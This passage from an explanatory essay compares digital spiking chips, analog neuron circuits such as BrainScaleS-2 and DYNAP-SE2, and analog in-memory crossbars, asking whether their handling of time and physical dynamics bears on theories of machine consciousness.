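| Loihi, Loihi 2 | Number in memory | Once per step, after all cores have finished the last one | No |
| SpiNNaker, SpiNNaker2 | Number in memory | When the core's program updates it, typically every 1 ms | No |
| Spikey, BrainScaleS | Voltage on a capacitor | Continuously | Yes |
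| Neurogrid, DYNAP-SE | Electrical state of an analog circuit | Continuously | Yes |

The error matters to Chandaria and colleagues' argument that neuromorphic hardware is more likely than an ordinary computer to have parts that physically constrain one another, which some theories require for consciousness. Neurons on digital chips aren't in continuous contact, so for these chips the argument has to rest on the closeness of memory to processing and on the many cores that work at once.

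### Whether experience needs continuous time

The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano thinks discrete time is a serious obstacle to machine consciousness. In The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, he imagines slowing a supposedly conscious AI until its clock ticks once a year, and asks whether it would be frozen in one subjective state all year. He argues that most theories implicitly tie consciousness to the brain's continuous dynamics. On these theories, consciousness "is like music: It exists only as it flows through time". He makes an exception for integrated information theory, which he regards as a theory of fundamental physics.

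Buonomano's objection is to conventional computers, but it also applies to Loihi. If Loihi's cores stopped between two steps, every neuron would keep its stored value, and the network could resume a year later and produce the same spikes it would have produced without the pause. An analog neuron can't be paused this way because its capacitor keeps leaking. According to Dror, Bergerbest and Salti's *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), Buonomano leaves open whether artificial systems with continuous-time dynamics could be conscious. His requirement therefore separates neuromorphic chips by how they work instead of excluding them all because they aren't alive.

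The pausing argument is weaker than it looks. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes a similar puzzle from the philosopher Derek Shiller, who asks whether an experience would stretch across a thousand-year pause or whether the subject would feel nothing during it. A computational functionalist can reply that the subject feels nothing during the pause and doesn't notice it, because the next state depends only on the last one, which is strange but not contradictory. If someone could stop every process in a human brain and restart them all perfectly, the person presumably wouldn't notice either, and nobody would infer that they had been unconscious before the stop.

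*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that in practice nobody can pause a brain in the middle of an action, and that even if they could, events around it would continue, so a cook's pan would boil over. But this depends partly on how the brain is connected to its surroundings, and a digital chip can be connected in a similar way. Rajendran and colleagues describe a TrueNorth system with a camera that recognised the start of hand gestures within 105 milliseconds, and pausing that system would make it miss the gesture.

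Functionalists could also accept that timing matters. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* cites a proposal by O'Ritchie and Klein that in real-time computing, correct timing is part of the task itself. The paper treats this as an enriched view of computation that amends functionalism without rejecting it. This view would give a real-time chip an advantage over a program that can run at any speed. But it doesn't require continuous time, since a chip that completes each one-millisecond step on schedule could satisfy it.

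Buonomano also objects that a computer doesn't update all the states in a time step simultaneously. The processor and the number of cores determine which states it updates together, so any conscious states would depend on these details even if the outputs were identical. In TrueNorth, for example, 4,096 cores work in parallel, but each core updates its neurons, up to 256 of them, one at a time. A functionalist would say that the order of updates within a step is irrelevant because it doesn't affect the result.

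Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, frames this disagreement as a choice between two principles, which he calls Chord and Arpeggio. Chord requires the physical ingredients of a unified experience to be present at the same time, while Arpeggio requires only that they occur within the same short window. Chord would rule out many experiences on strictly sequential hardware. Its implications for a digital spiking chip are less clear. The cores work simultaneously, and the voltages of all the neurons are in memory together throughout a step, but a stored number may not count as contributing to an experience.

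Another argument starts from how experience seems. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* argues that experience flows and does not "stutter from one state to another", so a bare sequence of states can't capture it. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, since a film also looks continuous though it is made of separate frames. Some vision researchers think that perception becomes conscious at discrete moments, after unconscious processing that can last hundreds of milliseconds. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) models consciousness in a machine with about ten clock ticks a second, a rate chosen to match the brain's alpha rhythm. But even if human experience comes in discrete moments, continuously varying neurons produce them, so the discreteness of perception would not show that a discrete mechanism is enough.

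### Chaos and what a digital copy keeps

Seth is concerned about accuracy, since digital computers can generally only approximate a chaotic process. If small errors in a network doubled every 10 milliseconds, an error of one part in a million would grow as large as the signal in about 200 milliseconds. If a brain is chaotic in this way, a digital copy would soon produce different spikes, however carefully its makers had measured the original.

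In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Ulysse Klatzmann and Adrien Doerig compare the brain with the atmosphere. Their comparison relies on the fact that a chaotic system has an attractor, a set of states within which it keeps moving once it has settled down. A digital version can leave the exact path of the original and still have the same long-run statistics. In a model of the brain, these might include how often neurons fire, which ones tend to fire together, and how long a pattern of activity lasts.

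However, a digital system does not automatically preserve the attractor. Moving spikes to step boundaries makes neurons fire together more than they should, which could change the overall activity pattern in some networks. Researchers can check for this by running the same network with steps of 1 millisecond and 0.1 milliseconds. If the individual spikes differ but the statistics agree, the longer step probably hasn't distorted those statistics.

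Such a check can't answer Milinkovic and Aru's objection that even a close approximation leaves out the continuous process itself. Seth and Buonomano could raise much the same objection to a network with the right statistics.

Klatzmann and Doerig want anyone who claims that continuity matters for consciousness to explain why, and to predict when consciousness should be present or absent. They suggest, for example, that someone who thinks chaos is the reason might predict consciousness only when the brain is in certain regions of its attractor. Researchers could test that by comparing conscious and unconscious people. A test for continuity itself is much harder to devise, because a brain's voltages vary continuously both under anaesthesia and in wakefulness, and no experimenter can make a living brain run in steps.

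## Analog circuits that obey neuron equations

An analog neuron circuit represents its membrane potential as the voltage on a capacitor. Charge physically leaks from the capacitor, so the voltage follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. The circuit needs no adder for its inputs, because currents that flow into a shared wire sum.

Engineers disagree about whether these circuits solve the neuron equations. Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, write that while a network runs on their chip, "no differential equation gets solved", because the voltages and currents themselves change as the neural quantities would. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* describes the circuits of the previous BrainScaleS generation as "implicitly solving" the equations. The disagreement is mostly verbal, since on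 either description no part of the chip calculates the next voltage from the last one. A dropped stone likewise follows an equation without calculating anything, and anyone who wants the solution can film the stone and measure its position.

### Transistors below threshold

In a transistor, a voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls the current between two others, the source and the drain. Mead's group worked below the transistor's threshold, the gate voltage at which digital designers treat it as switched on. The current there is exponential because heat gives electrons a spread of energies, called the Boltzmann distribution. The number with enough energy to enter the channel between source and drain falls exponentially as the barrier rises. Hynna and Boahen (2007), in *Thermodynamically Equivalent Silicon Models of Voltage-Dependent Ion Channels*, give the current as

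I = I₀ (e^((κV_G − V_S)/U_T) − e^((κV_G − V_D)/U_T))

V_G, V_S and V_D are the gate, source and drain voltages, I₀ is a baseline current, and κ is the share of a change in gate voltage that reaches the channel. U_T, the thermal voltage, is 25.4 millivolts at room temperature. The first exponential describes electrons entering from the source. The second describes electrons entering from the drain and becomes negligible once the drain is about 100 millivolts above the source. If κ is 0.7, a typical value, raising the gate by 84 millivolts multiplies the current by ten.

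An ion channel is a protein that must cross an energy barrier to open or close. The membrane potential alters the barrier, so the rates of opening and closing also depend exponentially on voltage. Hynna and Boahen call transistors "thermodynamic isomorphs" of ion channels for this reason. Although each channel is a single molecule, Mead pointed out in 1990 that nerve membranes use large populations of channels, much as transistors use large populations of electrons.

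The likeness has limits, and Hynna and Boahen ran into them when they tried to build a channel. If u is the fraction of a channel population's gates that are open, then

du/dt = α(V) (1 − u) − β(V) u

where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close. A change in membrane potential raises one rate and lowers the other. A transistor's gate voltage, however, shifts the barriers at both ends of the transistor in the same direction. The circuit also needs a capacitor to keep track of u, and a capacitor attached to the source or drain would change the barrier as it charged. In a cell, the number of open gates has no such direct effect on the barrier. So Hynna and Boahen used two transistors, one for each rate, and a capacitor whose voltage represents the logarithm of u. Their full design has eight transistors. It reproduces a property that earlier silicon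 channels lacked, which is that the channel's speed of response varies with the voltage.

Farquhar and Hasler (2005), in *A Bio-Physically Inspired Silicon Neuron*, built a silicon neuron with separate sodium and potassium channels from six transistors and four capacitors. The larger chips described below omit individual channels and reproduce a simpler equation for the whole cell.

### The BrainScaleS-2 neuron

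BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, has 512 neuron circuits, each with a column of 256 synapses. The circuits implement the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, which adds two currents to the leaky model:

C dV/dt = −g (V − V_rest) + g Δ e^((V − V_T)/Δ) − w + I

τ_w dw/dt = a (V − V_rest) − w

*An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon* (Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit block for nearly every term in the AdEx equations.

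- C dV/dt is the charging current, as in the leaky model. On the chip, C is a capacitor of up to about 2.47 picofarads.
- −g (V − V_rest) is the leak, where g is the conductance, or 1/R in the simpler model. A small amplifier supplies a current proportional to the difference between V and V_rest. Transistors respond to voltage along a curve, so the designers chose an arrangement that makes the response nearly straight.
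- g Δ e^((V − V_T)/Δ) is a runaway current that starts the spike, roughly as opening sodium channels do. V_T sets where it takes over and Δ sets how abruptly. If Δ is 2 millivolts, the current at 10 millivolts below V_T is under 1 per cent of its value at V_T, and at 4 millivolts above it is more than seven times that value. A single transistor below threshold generates this exponential, accurately over a thousandfold range of current.
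- −w is the adaptation current, which makes a neuron that has just been active harder to fire. It follows V with strength a and time constant τ_w, and each spike increases it by a further amount b. A second capacitor holds it as a voltage.
- I is the input from synapses and from outside the chip.

Spikes and resets work as in the leaky model, except that the circuit holds V at the reset value for a short refractory period.

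The synapses are partly digital. In Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues' *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020), an incoming spike is a 6-bit address that travels along a row of synapses. Each synapse compares the address with one stored in its own memory. If they match, it produces a pulse of current that typically lasts 4 nanoseconds. The pulse's height is proportional to the synapse's weight, a 6-bit number with 64 possible values. The row determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits the neuron. The pulse changes the charge on a long wire and a resistance gradually restores it, so the neuron receives an exponentially fading input from a digital event.

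The chip's capacitors are small and its currents comparatively large, so its neurons run about a thousand times faster than living ones. A membrane time constant of 10 microseconds on the chip corresponds to 10 milliseconds in a living cell.

### How closely the circuits follow the model

Billaudelle and colleagues tested whether 128 neuron circuits could reproduce firing patterns that an earlier study had produced with the model. Depending on its parameters, a model neuron given the same steady current may fire at lengthening intervals, fire in regular bursts, or fire briefly and then stop. All 128 circuits reproduced the patterns, with slight deviations in the timing and number of spikes.

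At Heidelberg, Huhle, Kaiser and colleagues later reversed the problem, using neural networks to infer four settings that would reproduce a recorded voltage trace (*Reproduction of AdEx dynamics on neuromorphic hardware*, 2024). When they ran the chip with the inferred settings, the new traces matched the target closely until the second spike and then drifted away. Repeated runs with the original settings also drifted apart after the second spike, so electrical noise explains some of the divergence, but the inferred settings produced a wider spread.

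Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026), in *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, inferred seven settings after training on 600,000 recordings. Their best method reproduced most target traces closely. For two of the failures, they then ran the original settings 100 times each. The settings behind a one-spike target produced no spike in 4 runs, and those behind a two-spike target produced only one spike in 24 runs.

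In both studies, the target traces came from the chip itself. Kaiser and colleagues plan to try recordings from living neurons next. So far, the circuits follow a simplified model's firing pattern well and its exact timing less well, but this evidence doesn't show how closely they match any particular cell.

Analog neurons, like living ones, vary in their responses from run to run, which is relevant to the thought experiment about replacing neurons with devices. Chalmers replied to Godfrey-Smith that a device only has to do something the neuron might have done. Analog neurons would support this reply only if their range of responses matched a living neuron's, including how that range changes with the neuron's history. These studies did not test that.

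The variation also means that the settings and the input aren't enough to predict the chip's next spike, so the chip lacks the strict algorithmic closure of a digital one. This is a weak form of what Milinkovic and Aru want, because noise in a transistor lets small-scale events affect the chip's spikes only by adding randomness. They have in mind ion channels and dendrites whose organised activity shapes the network and responds to it.

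### A chip that runs at the brain's pace

DYNAP-SE2, developed mainly at the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, runs in real time to process speech or gestures as they happen. *DYNAP-SE2* (Richter, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip with 1,024 neurons, each with 64 synapses, and 4-bit weights. The neuron circuits operate their transistors below threshold throughout, and their leak works differently from BrainScaleS-2's.

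A small constant current, I_leak, drains the capacitor, so its voltage falls in a straight line. This voltage controls a transistor whose current, I_mem, depends on it exponentially. Each equal drop in voltage therefore divides I_mem by the same factor, and I_mem decays exponentially, just as the voltage of a leaky membrane does. With an input current I_in, and as long as I_mem is well above an adjustable current I_gain, the circuit obeys

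τ dI_mem/dt = −I_mem + (I_gain/I_leak) I_in, where τ = C U_T/(κ I_leak)

The capacitor is 7.72 picofarads, so if κ is 0.7, a time constant of 20 milliseconds requires a leak current of about 14 picoamperes. With currents this low, the voltage on a capacitor that fits on a chip can change as slowly as the voltage across a cell membrane. At the lowest leak setting, a neuron can retain a trace of its input for about five seconds.

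In this chip, a current obeys the membrane equation, and the capacitor's voltage is related to the logarithm of that current. The chip has two circuits for generating spikes. One only detects a threshold, while the other has an exponential upswing, as in the model used in Heidelberg. The second is more lifelike, but it sometimes sends several pulses for one spike, and Richter and colleagues consider it unsuitable for complex networks.

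### Mismatch, noise and calibration

No two transistors come out of a factory exactly alike. Engineers call these fixed differences mismatch, and below threshold the exponential law magnifies them. A difference equivalent to 5 millivolts at the gate changes the current by about 15 per cent. Circuits also have noise, which changes from moment to moment, and their properties drift with temperature and age.

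On the DYNAP chips, all 256 neurons in a core share most of their settings, because setting every neuron and synapse separately would take about a million parameters. One setting therefore produces a range of behaviour, as *Synaptic Delays for Temporal Feature Detection in Dynamic Neuromorphic Processors* (2019) describes for the original DYNAP-SE. In *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware*, Mehta, AlKilany and colleagues (2026) put the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) at up to 0.2 on the same chip. They set the membrane time constant to 40 milliseconds. If it were normally distributed with that much variation, about a third of the neurons would have time constants outside the range of 32 to 48 milliseconds.

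Users can average out the differences between silicon neurons or exploit them. *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) averages them out by using ten silicon neurons as one unit. *Continuous signal sparse encoding using analog neuromorphic variability* (2025) uses the differences to encode a signal. The designers of DYNAP-SE2 deliberately added mismatch, with a component that varies by 37 per cent, to give the synapses a range of delays.

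BrainScaleS-2 has 24 adjustable analog parameters for each neuron, so engineers can calibrate each neuron separately. Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, explain the procedure for the first-generation system. Software tries a series of control values on a neuron, measures, for example, how fast its synaptic input decays, and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the control value for any decay time a user wants. After calibration, firing thresholds still varied by about 0.5 per cent and membrane time constants by about 10 per cent, mostly because the analog memory stored the control values slightly differently each time. Schmitt and colleagues then trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using the hardware's activity to adjust the weights. After several tens of training rounds, the network was nearly as accurate as an ideal software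 version, so learning can compensate for imperfections that remain after calibration.

Mead thought that nervous systems do the same. He wrote in 1990 that no two receptors have the same sensitivity and no two synapses the same strength, and that the problem is worse in tissue than in silicon. He gave no measurements, so his remark doesn't show that the amounts of variation are comparable. His main point was that brains adapt continually. He described a later silicon retina that imitated this adaptation using ultraviolet light. The light let charge leak on to or off an insulated part of each pixel until all the pixels gave similar outputs.

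Variation among analog circuits differs from variation among biological neurons more clearly in origin than in size. Circuit mismatch arises by accident during manufacture. Neurons also differ partly by chance, but they belong to different types, have different histories and continually regulate themselves. On BrainScaleS-2, calibration software does most of the correcting from outside the neuron. DYNAP-SE2 comes closer to self-regulation, with a circuit that slowly adjusts a neuron's sensitivity to keep its firing rate near a target. In one measurement by Richter and colleagues, this adjustment took about 15 minutes.

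### What stays digital

Besides carrying the spikes, digital circuits on both chips store the weights and settings.

| Part | Living neuron | BrainScaleS-2 | DYNAP-SE2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane potential | Voltage across the membrane | Voltage on a capacitor | Current controlled by a capacitor's voltage |
| Leak | Ions passing through channels | Current from an amplifier | Constant current draining the capacitor |
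| Synaptic strength | Amount of chemical released and the receptors' response | 6-bit number | 4-bit number |
| Spike in transit | Voltage change that travels along the axon | Digital address | Digital address |
| Settings | Channels and other molecules in the cell | Digital values converted to voltages and currents | Digital values converted to currents, mostly shared by a core |

DYNAP-SE2 routes its spikes without a clock. BrainScaleS-2 aligns them with a 125-megahertz clock, which rounds their times to steps of 8 nanoseconds. Because the chip runs a thousand times faster than a brain, each step corresponds to 8 microseconds of biological time, 125 times finer than the one-millisecond step typical of TrueNorth. BrainScaleS-2 also has two digital processors that can read the analog signals and rewrite the weights, so learning passes through a program instead of changing the synapse directly,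 as it does in a brain.

Analog neurons can't share one circuit by taking turns, as TrueNorth's do, because each has to keep running, so a larger network needs more chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, describe a unit that can hold 24 chips, with about 12,000 neurons, and a planned system of at least 120 chips, with more than 61,000 neurons. The digital Hala Point can hold over a billion neurons. Within a group of up to 12 chips, a spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips, equivalent to about a millisecond of brain time.

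### Does a shared equation mean a shared process?

Obeying a neuron equation is not enough to show that a circuit contains a neural process. A cup of coffee on a weak hotplate loses heat to the room faster the hotter it is, while the hotplate adds heat. Its temperature therefore follows the leaky membrane equation, with temperature in place of voltage and heat flow in place of current, but nobody would conclude that the cup contains a neural process.

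A neuron's membrane is a capacitor. On the BrainScaleS-2 chip, as *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* notes, the membrane potential is also a physical voltage across a capacitor, and it evolves continuously. In both cases, charge builds up across an insulator and leaks away, and the voltage determines when a spike occurs. At this level of description, the chip and the cell share a physical process as well as an equation. Their voltages differ in scale. On the earlier BrainScaleS system, Schmitt and colleagues used 1 volt to represent a resting potential of −40 millivolts.

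The resemblance is looser for DYNAP-SE2, where the membrane variable is a current. Its transistors follow the same exponential law that makes transistors resemble ion channels, but they don't play an ion channel's part in the circuit, because the law is used to produce the leak, which is a linear current in the standard neuron equation. In BrainScaleS-2, the exponential transistor supplies the runaway current at the start of a spike, which is the part of the model that represents voltage-dependent channels.

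Neurons and chips work differently below the level of charge and voltage. A current in a neuron consists of particular ions crossing the membrane, and the cell has to keep pumping them back to maintain its resting potential. The chip's resting voltage comes from a stored setting and a power supply. The kind of ion also matters. Hynna and Boahen point out that a wider spike may let more calcium into a cell, which can alter the cell's later behaviour. A longer pulse on a chip brings in no calcium. DYNAP-SE2 has what its designers call a calcium current, but this is an electronic current that tracks how often the neuron has fired. It imitates one effect of calcium, and the chip would need further circuits to imitate each of the others. Mead also acknowledged this difference, noting that the nervous system's state variables include chemical concentrations as well as electrical charge.

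How much this matters depends on which part of the process someone thinks experience requires. Milinkovic and Aru's condition of hybrid computation requires continuous changes and discrete events that affect one another, and both chips have these in their hardware. They also meet Buonomano's requirement of continuous dynamics, at least within each neuron. But someone who thinks the movement of ions is essential would reject both chips even if their voltages matched a neuron's perfectly. Pehle and colleagues call BrainScaleS "a physical replica of the most commonly used reductionist view" of the brain, so it replicates a model of the brain. Matching that model more closely can't settle the disagreement, because its equations contain a voltage and an adaptation current but no ions.

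## Matrix arithmetic in analog memory arrays

Much of the computation in language models and other conventional neural networks consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of stored weights. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) point out in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* that fetching the weights can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. Analog in-memory computing avoids the fetching by multiplying inside the memory. It computes with voltages and currents, as analog neuron circuits do, but it doesn't need anything like a neuron's continuing activity.

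### How a crossbar multiplies

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing, where it connects a row to a column. The cell stores a weight as a conductance, G, which measures how easily current passes through it. If the columns stay at 0 volts and a row is at voltage V, Ohm's law gives a current of G times V through each cell in the row. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column add up. The current in column j is therefore

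I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i

Suppose the first row is at 0.2 volts and its two cells have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens. The second row is at 0.1 volts, with conductances of 30 and 5. The first column then carries 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 microamperes, and the second carries 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5 microamperes. The grid does all four multiplications and both additions at once. An array of 256 by 256 cells does 65,536 multiplications at once. Conductances can't be negative, so designers usually represent a weight by the difference between the conductances of two cells.

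*Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* describes two common kinds of cell. Phase-change memory contains a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when amorphous, like glass. Resistive memory has tiny conductive filaments between two electrodes, and changing the filaments changes the conductance. Both keep their state without power.

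Setting a conductance takes trial and error. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM chip in which a pulse of current changes a cell's conductance, a circuit measures the result, and the next pulse corrects the error. This repeats until the conductance is close enough or the chip has made 30 attempts. After that, the weights stay fixed. The review *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* calls running an ordinary network "a mere read operation" on the array.

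### From numbers to currents and back

The multiplication is only one step in running a layer of a network. On IBM's chip, the full sequence is as follows.

1. A digital-to-analog converter turns each 8-bit input into a voltage pulse. The pulse's height is fixed and its length represents the number.
2. Currents flow through the cells and add up on the output wires.
3. An analog-to-digital converter on each output wire measures the total. The current drives an oscillator, which runs faster when the current is larger, and a counter counts its cycles.
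4. Digital circuits correct the result and add in the results of other arrays if the layer is too big for one. They then apply a nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without such a function, several layers in a row could do no more than a single multiplication.
5. The digital circuits round the result to 8 bits, and it becomes the input to the array that holds the next layer.

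Analog signals therefore exist only briefly, between two converters, and everything that passes from layer to layer is digital. Le Gallo and colleagues ran an image-recognition network this way and classified 92.81 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 93.67 per cent in software. The chip can do up to 9.76 trillion operations per joule in a fast, less precise mode, but all the accuracy experiments used a mode that does 2.48 trillion.

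### Noise, drift and the cost of conversion

Writing a cell's conductance leaves some error, and each reading adds electrical noise. Le Gallo and colleagues found that their arrays were about as accurate as a digital circuit with weights of 3 to 4 bits, or 8 to 16 possible values.

Phase-change cells also lose conductance over time, which engineers call drift. It follows

G(t) = G(t₀) (t/t₀)^(−ν)

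where G(t₀) is the conductance at an early time t₀, and ν sets the speed. If ν is 0.05, a cell loses 11 per cent of its conductance between the first second and the tenth, and 11 per cent of what remains between the first day and the tenth. If all cells drifted equally, multiplying every output by the same factor would correct the problem. But ν varies between cells, so this correction is only partial. It can still be good enough. In *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model*, which describes a small language model running on a phase-change chip, drift cost about 5 per cent accuracy over 30 days, and recalibration reduced the loss to under 1 per cent.

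The converters can also use more energy than the array itself. According to *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025), analog-to-digital converters often take up to 60 per cent of the energy and nearly 80 per cent of the area in such designs. They need so much of both because they must be precise. In an example from *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026), a column has 256 cells with 32 possible levels each, so its total can take about 32 × 256 = 8,192 values, and a converter needs 13 bits to tell them apart. According to *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026), each extra bit doubles a converter's power, or quadruples it once thermal noise is the limit. Going from 8 bits to 13 would therefore multiply the power by between 32 and 1,024.

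Designers therefore use coarser converters and accept the errors. Rounding loses small differences, and any total above the converter's range comes out as the maximum.

### Language models in analog memory

In *Analog Foundation Models*, IBM researchers Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) simulated Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft language model with more than 3 billion parameters, using the writing errors measured on the 64-core chip. The errors lowered its average score on nine benchmarks from 70.0 to 62.0 per cent, and its score on a set of mathematics problems from 79.9 to 58.5 per cent.

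The researchers then retrained the model to tolerate errors. The model generated 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, and they trained a copy to imitate it on this text while adding random noise to the copy's weights. They also clipped the largest weights, which lets the other weights use more of the available range of conductances, so a given error has less effect. In a simulation that included the chip's errors and 8-bit converters, the retrained model averaged 66.2 per cent, and scored 71.4 per cent on the mathematics problems.

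Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by changing how the numbers are spread over the array. Suppose two outputs are 8 and 0. A shared converter has to cover a range up to 8. If the array instead calculates their sum and their difference, each divided by the square root of 2, both come to about 5.7, and the converter can use finer steps over a smaller range. Digital circuits then recover the 8 and the 0. In a simulation of resistive memory with 6-bit converters, the score of the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 fell from 74.4 to 27.0 per cent, close to guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions. With this method and two related adjustments, it scored 72.2 per cent.

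These results come from simulations, partly because the chips have been too small for such models. The ALBERT model that ran on a real chip had 7.1 million distinct weights and scored on average 1.8 per cent below the software version. Phi-4 would fill more than 3,000 of IBM's 64-core chips. But density is improving quickly. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (*3D-NAND-CIM*, 2026) bonded a logic chip to a stack of flash memory and reached 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, Phi-4 would need roughly 30 square centimetres. Their prototype did 4.2 trillion operations per joule and scored within half a percentage point of software on an image-recognition test.

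In all of these designs for language models, the arrays hold fixed weights, and digital circuits handle attention, the operation that relates each new token to earlier ones. The model stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. It compares a third list from the new token, the query, with all the stored keys, and uses the results to combine the values. Because the keys and values change with every token, phase-change cells would be too slow to rewrite and would wear out too soon.

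In *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) propose storing attention keys and values in gain cells. In each cell, a capacitor holds a number as a voltage, and a transistor reads it without draining the capacitor. One array multiplies the query by the keys. A circuit then collects the charge from each output and emits a pulse whose length depends on the amount of charge. These pulses drive a second array, which holds the values, without analog-to-digital conversion between the two arrays. Simple counters measure the pulses at the end.

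In circuit simulations, this takes 65 nanoseconds per token and 6.1 nanojoules for each attention head, one of the units that work in parallel in a layer. Digital control and routing use about two thirds of the energy. Leroux and colleagues calculate that their design would be 300 times faster at attention than an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics processor and use 90,000 times less energy. These ratios compare a simulated circuit with measurements of a general-purpose processor, and a model this small probably uses only a small part of that processor. They also exclude the rest of the language model.

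The accuracy tests used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The adapted model scored 30.2 per cent on a test of common sense, against 31.1 for the original. On a test of predicting a word from a longer passage, it scored 27.9 against 32.6. The hardware may not explain all of the second gap, since a software model trained from scratch with the same procedure scored only 29.7.

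### One chip as neurons and as a calculator

Such arrays are fully analog, because they multiply and add using continuous physical quantities. But an ordinary crossbar carries nothing over from one multiplication to the next. Its currents depend only on the present input and on its conductances, which reflect the network's training, and they stop when the input ends. The circuit needs a moment to settle, and some designs use a pulse's length to represent a number, but neither makes the result depend on earlier inputs.

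BrainScaleS-2, the Heidelberg chip with analog neurons, can run spiking networks or do matrix arithmetic. In *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*, Müller, Arnold and colleagues (2022) explain that switching off the spikes, the leak, the adaptation and the exponential current turns its neuron circuits into integrators that only add up charge. The charge each synapse delivers is the product of its input, which sets how long the current flows, and its stored weight, which sets how strong the current is.

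*Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (Weis, Spilger and colleagues, 2020) describes one multiplication in this mode. The chip first resets every membrane voltage, which takes about a microsecond and erases what the neurons had accumulated. The inputs then arrive one after another. The chip waits 2 microseconds for the voltages to settle, and a converter reads them in another 1.5 microseconds.

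If two inputs each raise a neuron's voltage by 60 per cent of the distance to its threshold, the neuron fires in spiking mode when they arrive together. If they arrive 10 microseconds apart and the membrane time constant is also 10 microseconds, the first has decayed to 22 per cent when the second arrives, and the total of 82 per cent is too low for a spike. In integrator mode, the total is 120 per cent in both cases, so the converter gives the same reading. The same capacitor holds the charge in both modes, but the timing of the inputs affects the result only in spiking mode.

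In practice, Weis and colleagues left a weak leak switched on to keep the voltages stable, although they treat it as a possible source of distortion because the numbers being added contain no information about timing. In this mode, a network on the chip recognised handwritten digits with 98.0 per cent accuracy after retraining on the hardware, compared with 98.3 per cent in software.

Stradmann, Billaudelle and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstrating Analog Inference on the BrainScaleS-2 Mobile System*, used integrators "without any long-term internal dynamics" to detect an irregular heart rhythm in electrocardiograms. The system took 276 microseconds per patient and found 93.7 per cent of cases with 14 per cent false positives. Although a heartbeat is a process in time, the chip received it as lists of numbers and processed them layer by layer.

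Some engineers still call crossbars neuromorphic. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* uses the term because its brain-inspired hardware stores and computes in the same place. A synapse likewise both holds a connection's strength and applies it. But this resemblance concerns where storage and computation happen, while the biological views mostly concern what happens over time. A crossbar has little of the two-way influence that Milinkovic and Aru's hybrid computation requires, because a digital controller starts each continuous process and a converter ends it.

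Buonomano's pausing argument also applies to ordinary crossbars, because between layers everything the network needs is in digital memory or in the fixed weights. Physical drift in the cells would continue during a pause, but it depends mainly on how long ago the chip wrote them, so it is a poor match for Milinkovic and Aru's idea that activity and structure shape each other.

### Arrays that carry a history

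Some analog memory systems run recurrent networks, in which the output at one step returns as part of the input at the next, so earlier inputs continue to affect the result. Le Gallo and colleagues ran such networks on their chip to predict text and write captions for pictures. Digital registers held the memory carried from one step to the next, and the analog arrays only did the multiplications.

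Other designs put the feedback into the analog circuit itself. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* distinguishes open-loop crossbars, which multiply, from closed-loop ones, which perform the inverse operation. Given the column currents of 5 and 4.5 microamperes from the earlier example, a closed-loop circuit would find the row voltages of 0.2 and 0.1. Amplifiers feed the array's outputs back to it, and all the voltages affect one another until they settle. This is a dynamical process, but the circuit is useful because it settles, since its users want only the final voltages. A crossbar whose feedback kept it active would be more like a nervous system.

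Memory cells can also have short-lived states, and some laboratories build networks that exploit their fading responses. In a simple case, the gain cells for attention, the capacitors leak with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so a stored voltage decays exponentially, like the voltage across a leaky membrane without input. At the speed Leroux and colleagues assume, a stored key or value loses about 15 per cent of its strength after 1,024 further tokens. A pause of 5 milliseconds would erase 63 per cent of it, so this system couldn't simply stop and resume.

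Leroux and colleagues note that the fading need not be a defect, since some software networks deliberately give older tokens less weight. Time would then be part of the computation, as it is in a neuron, although the voltage in a gain cell changes only the size of a result, whereas a neuron's membrane potential affects when it fires. A digital controller sets when the next token is written and read.

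## Energy efficiency in chips and metabolism in organisms

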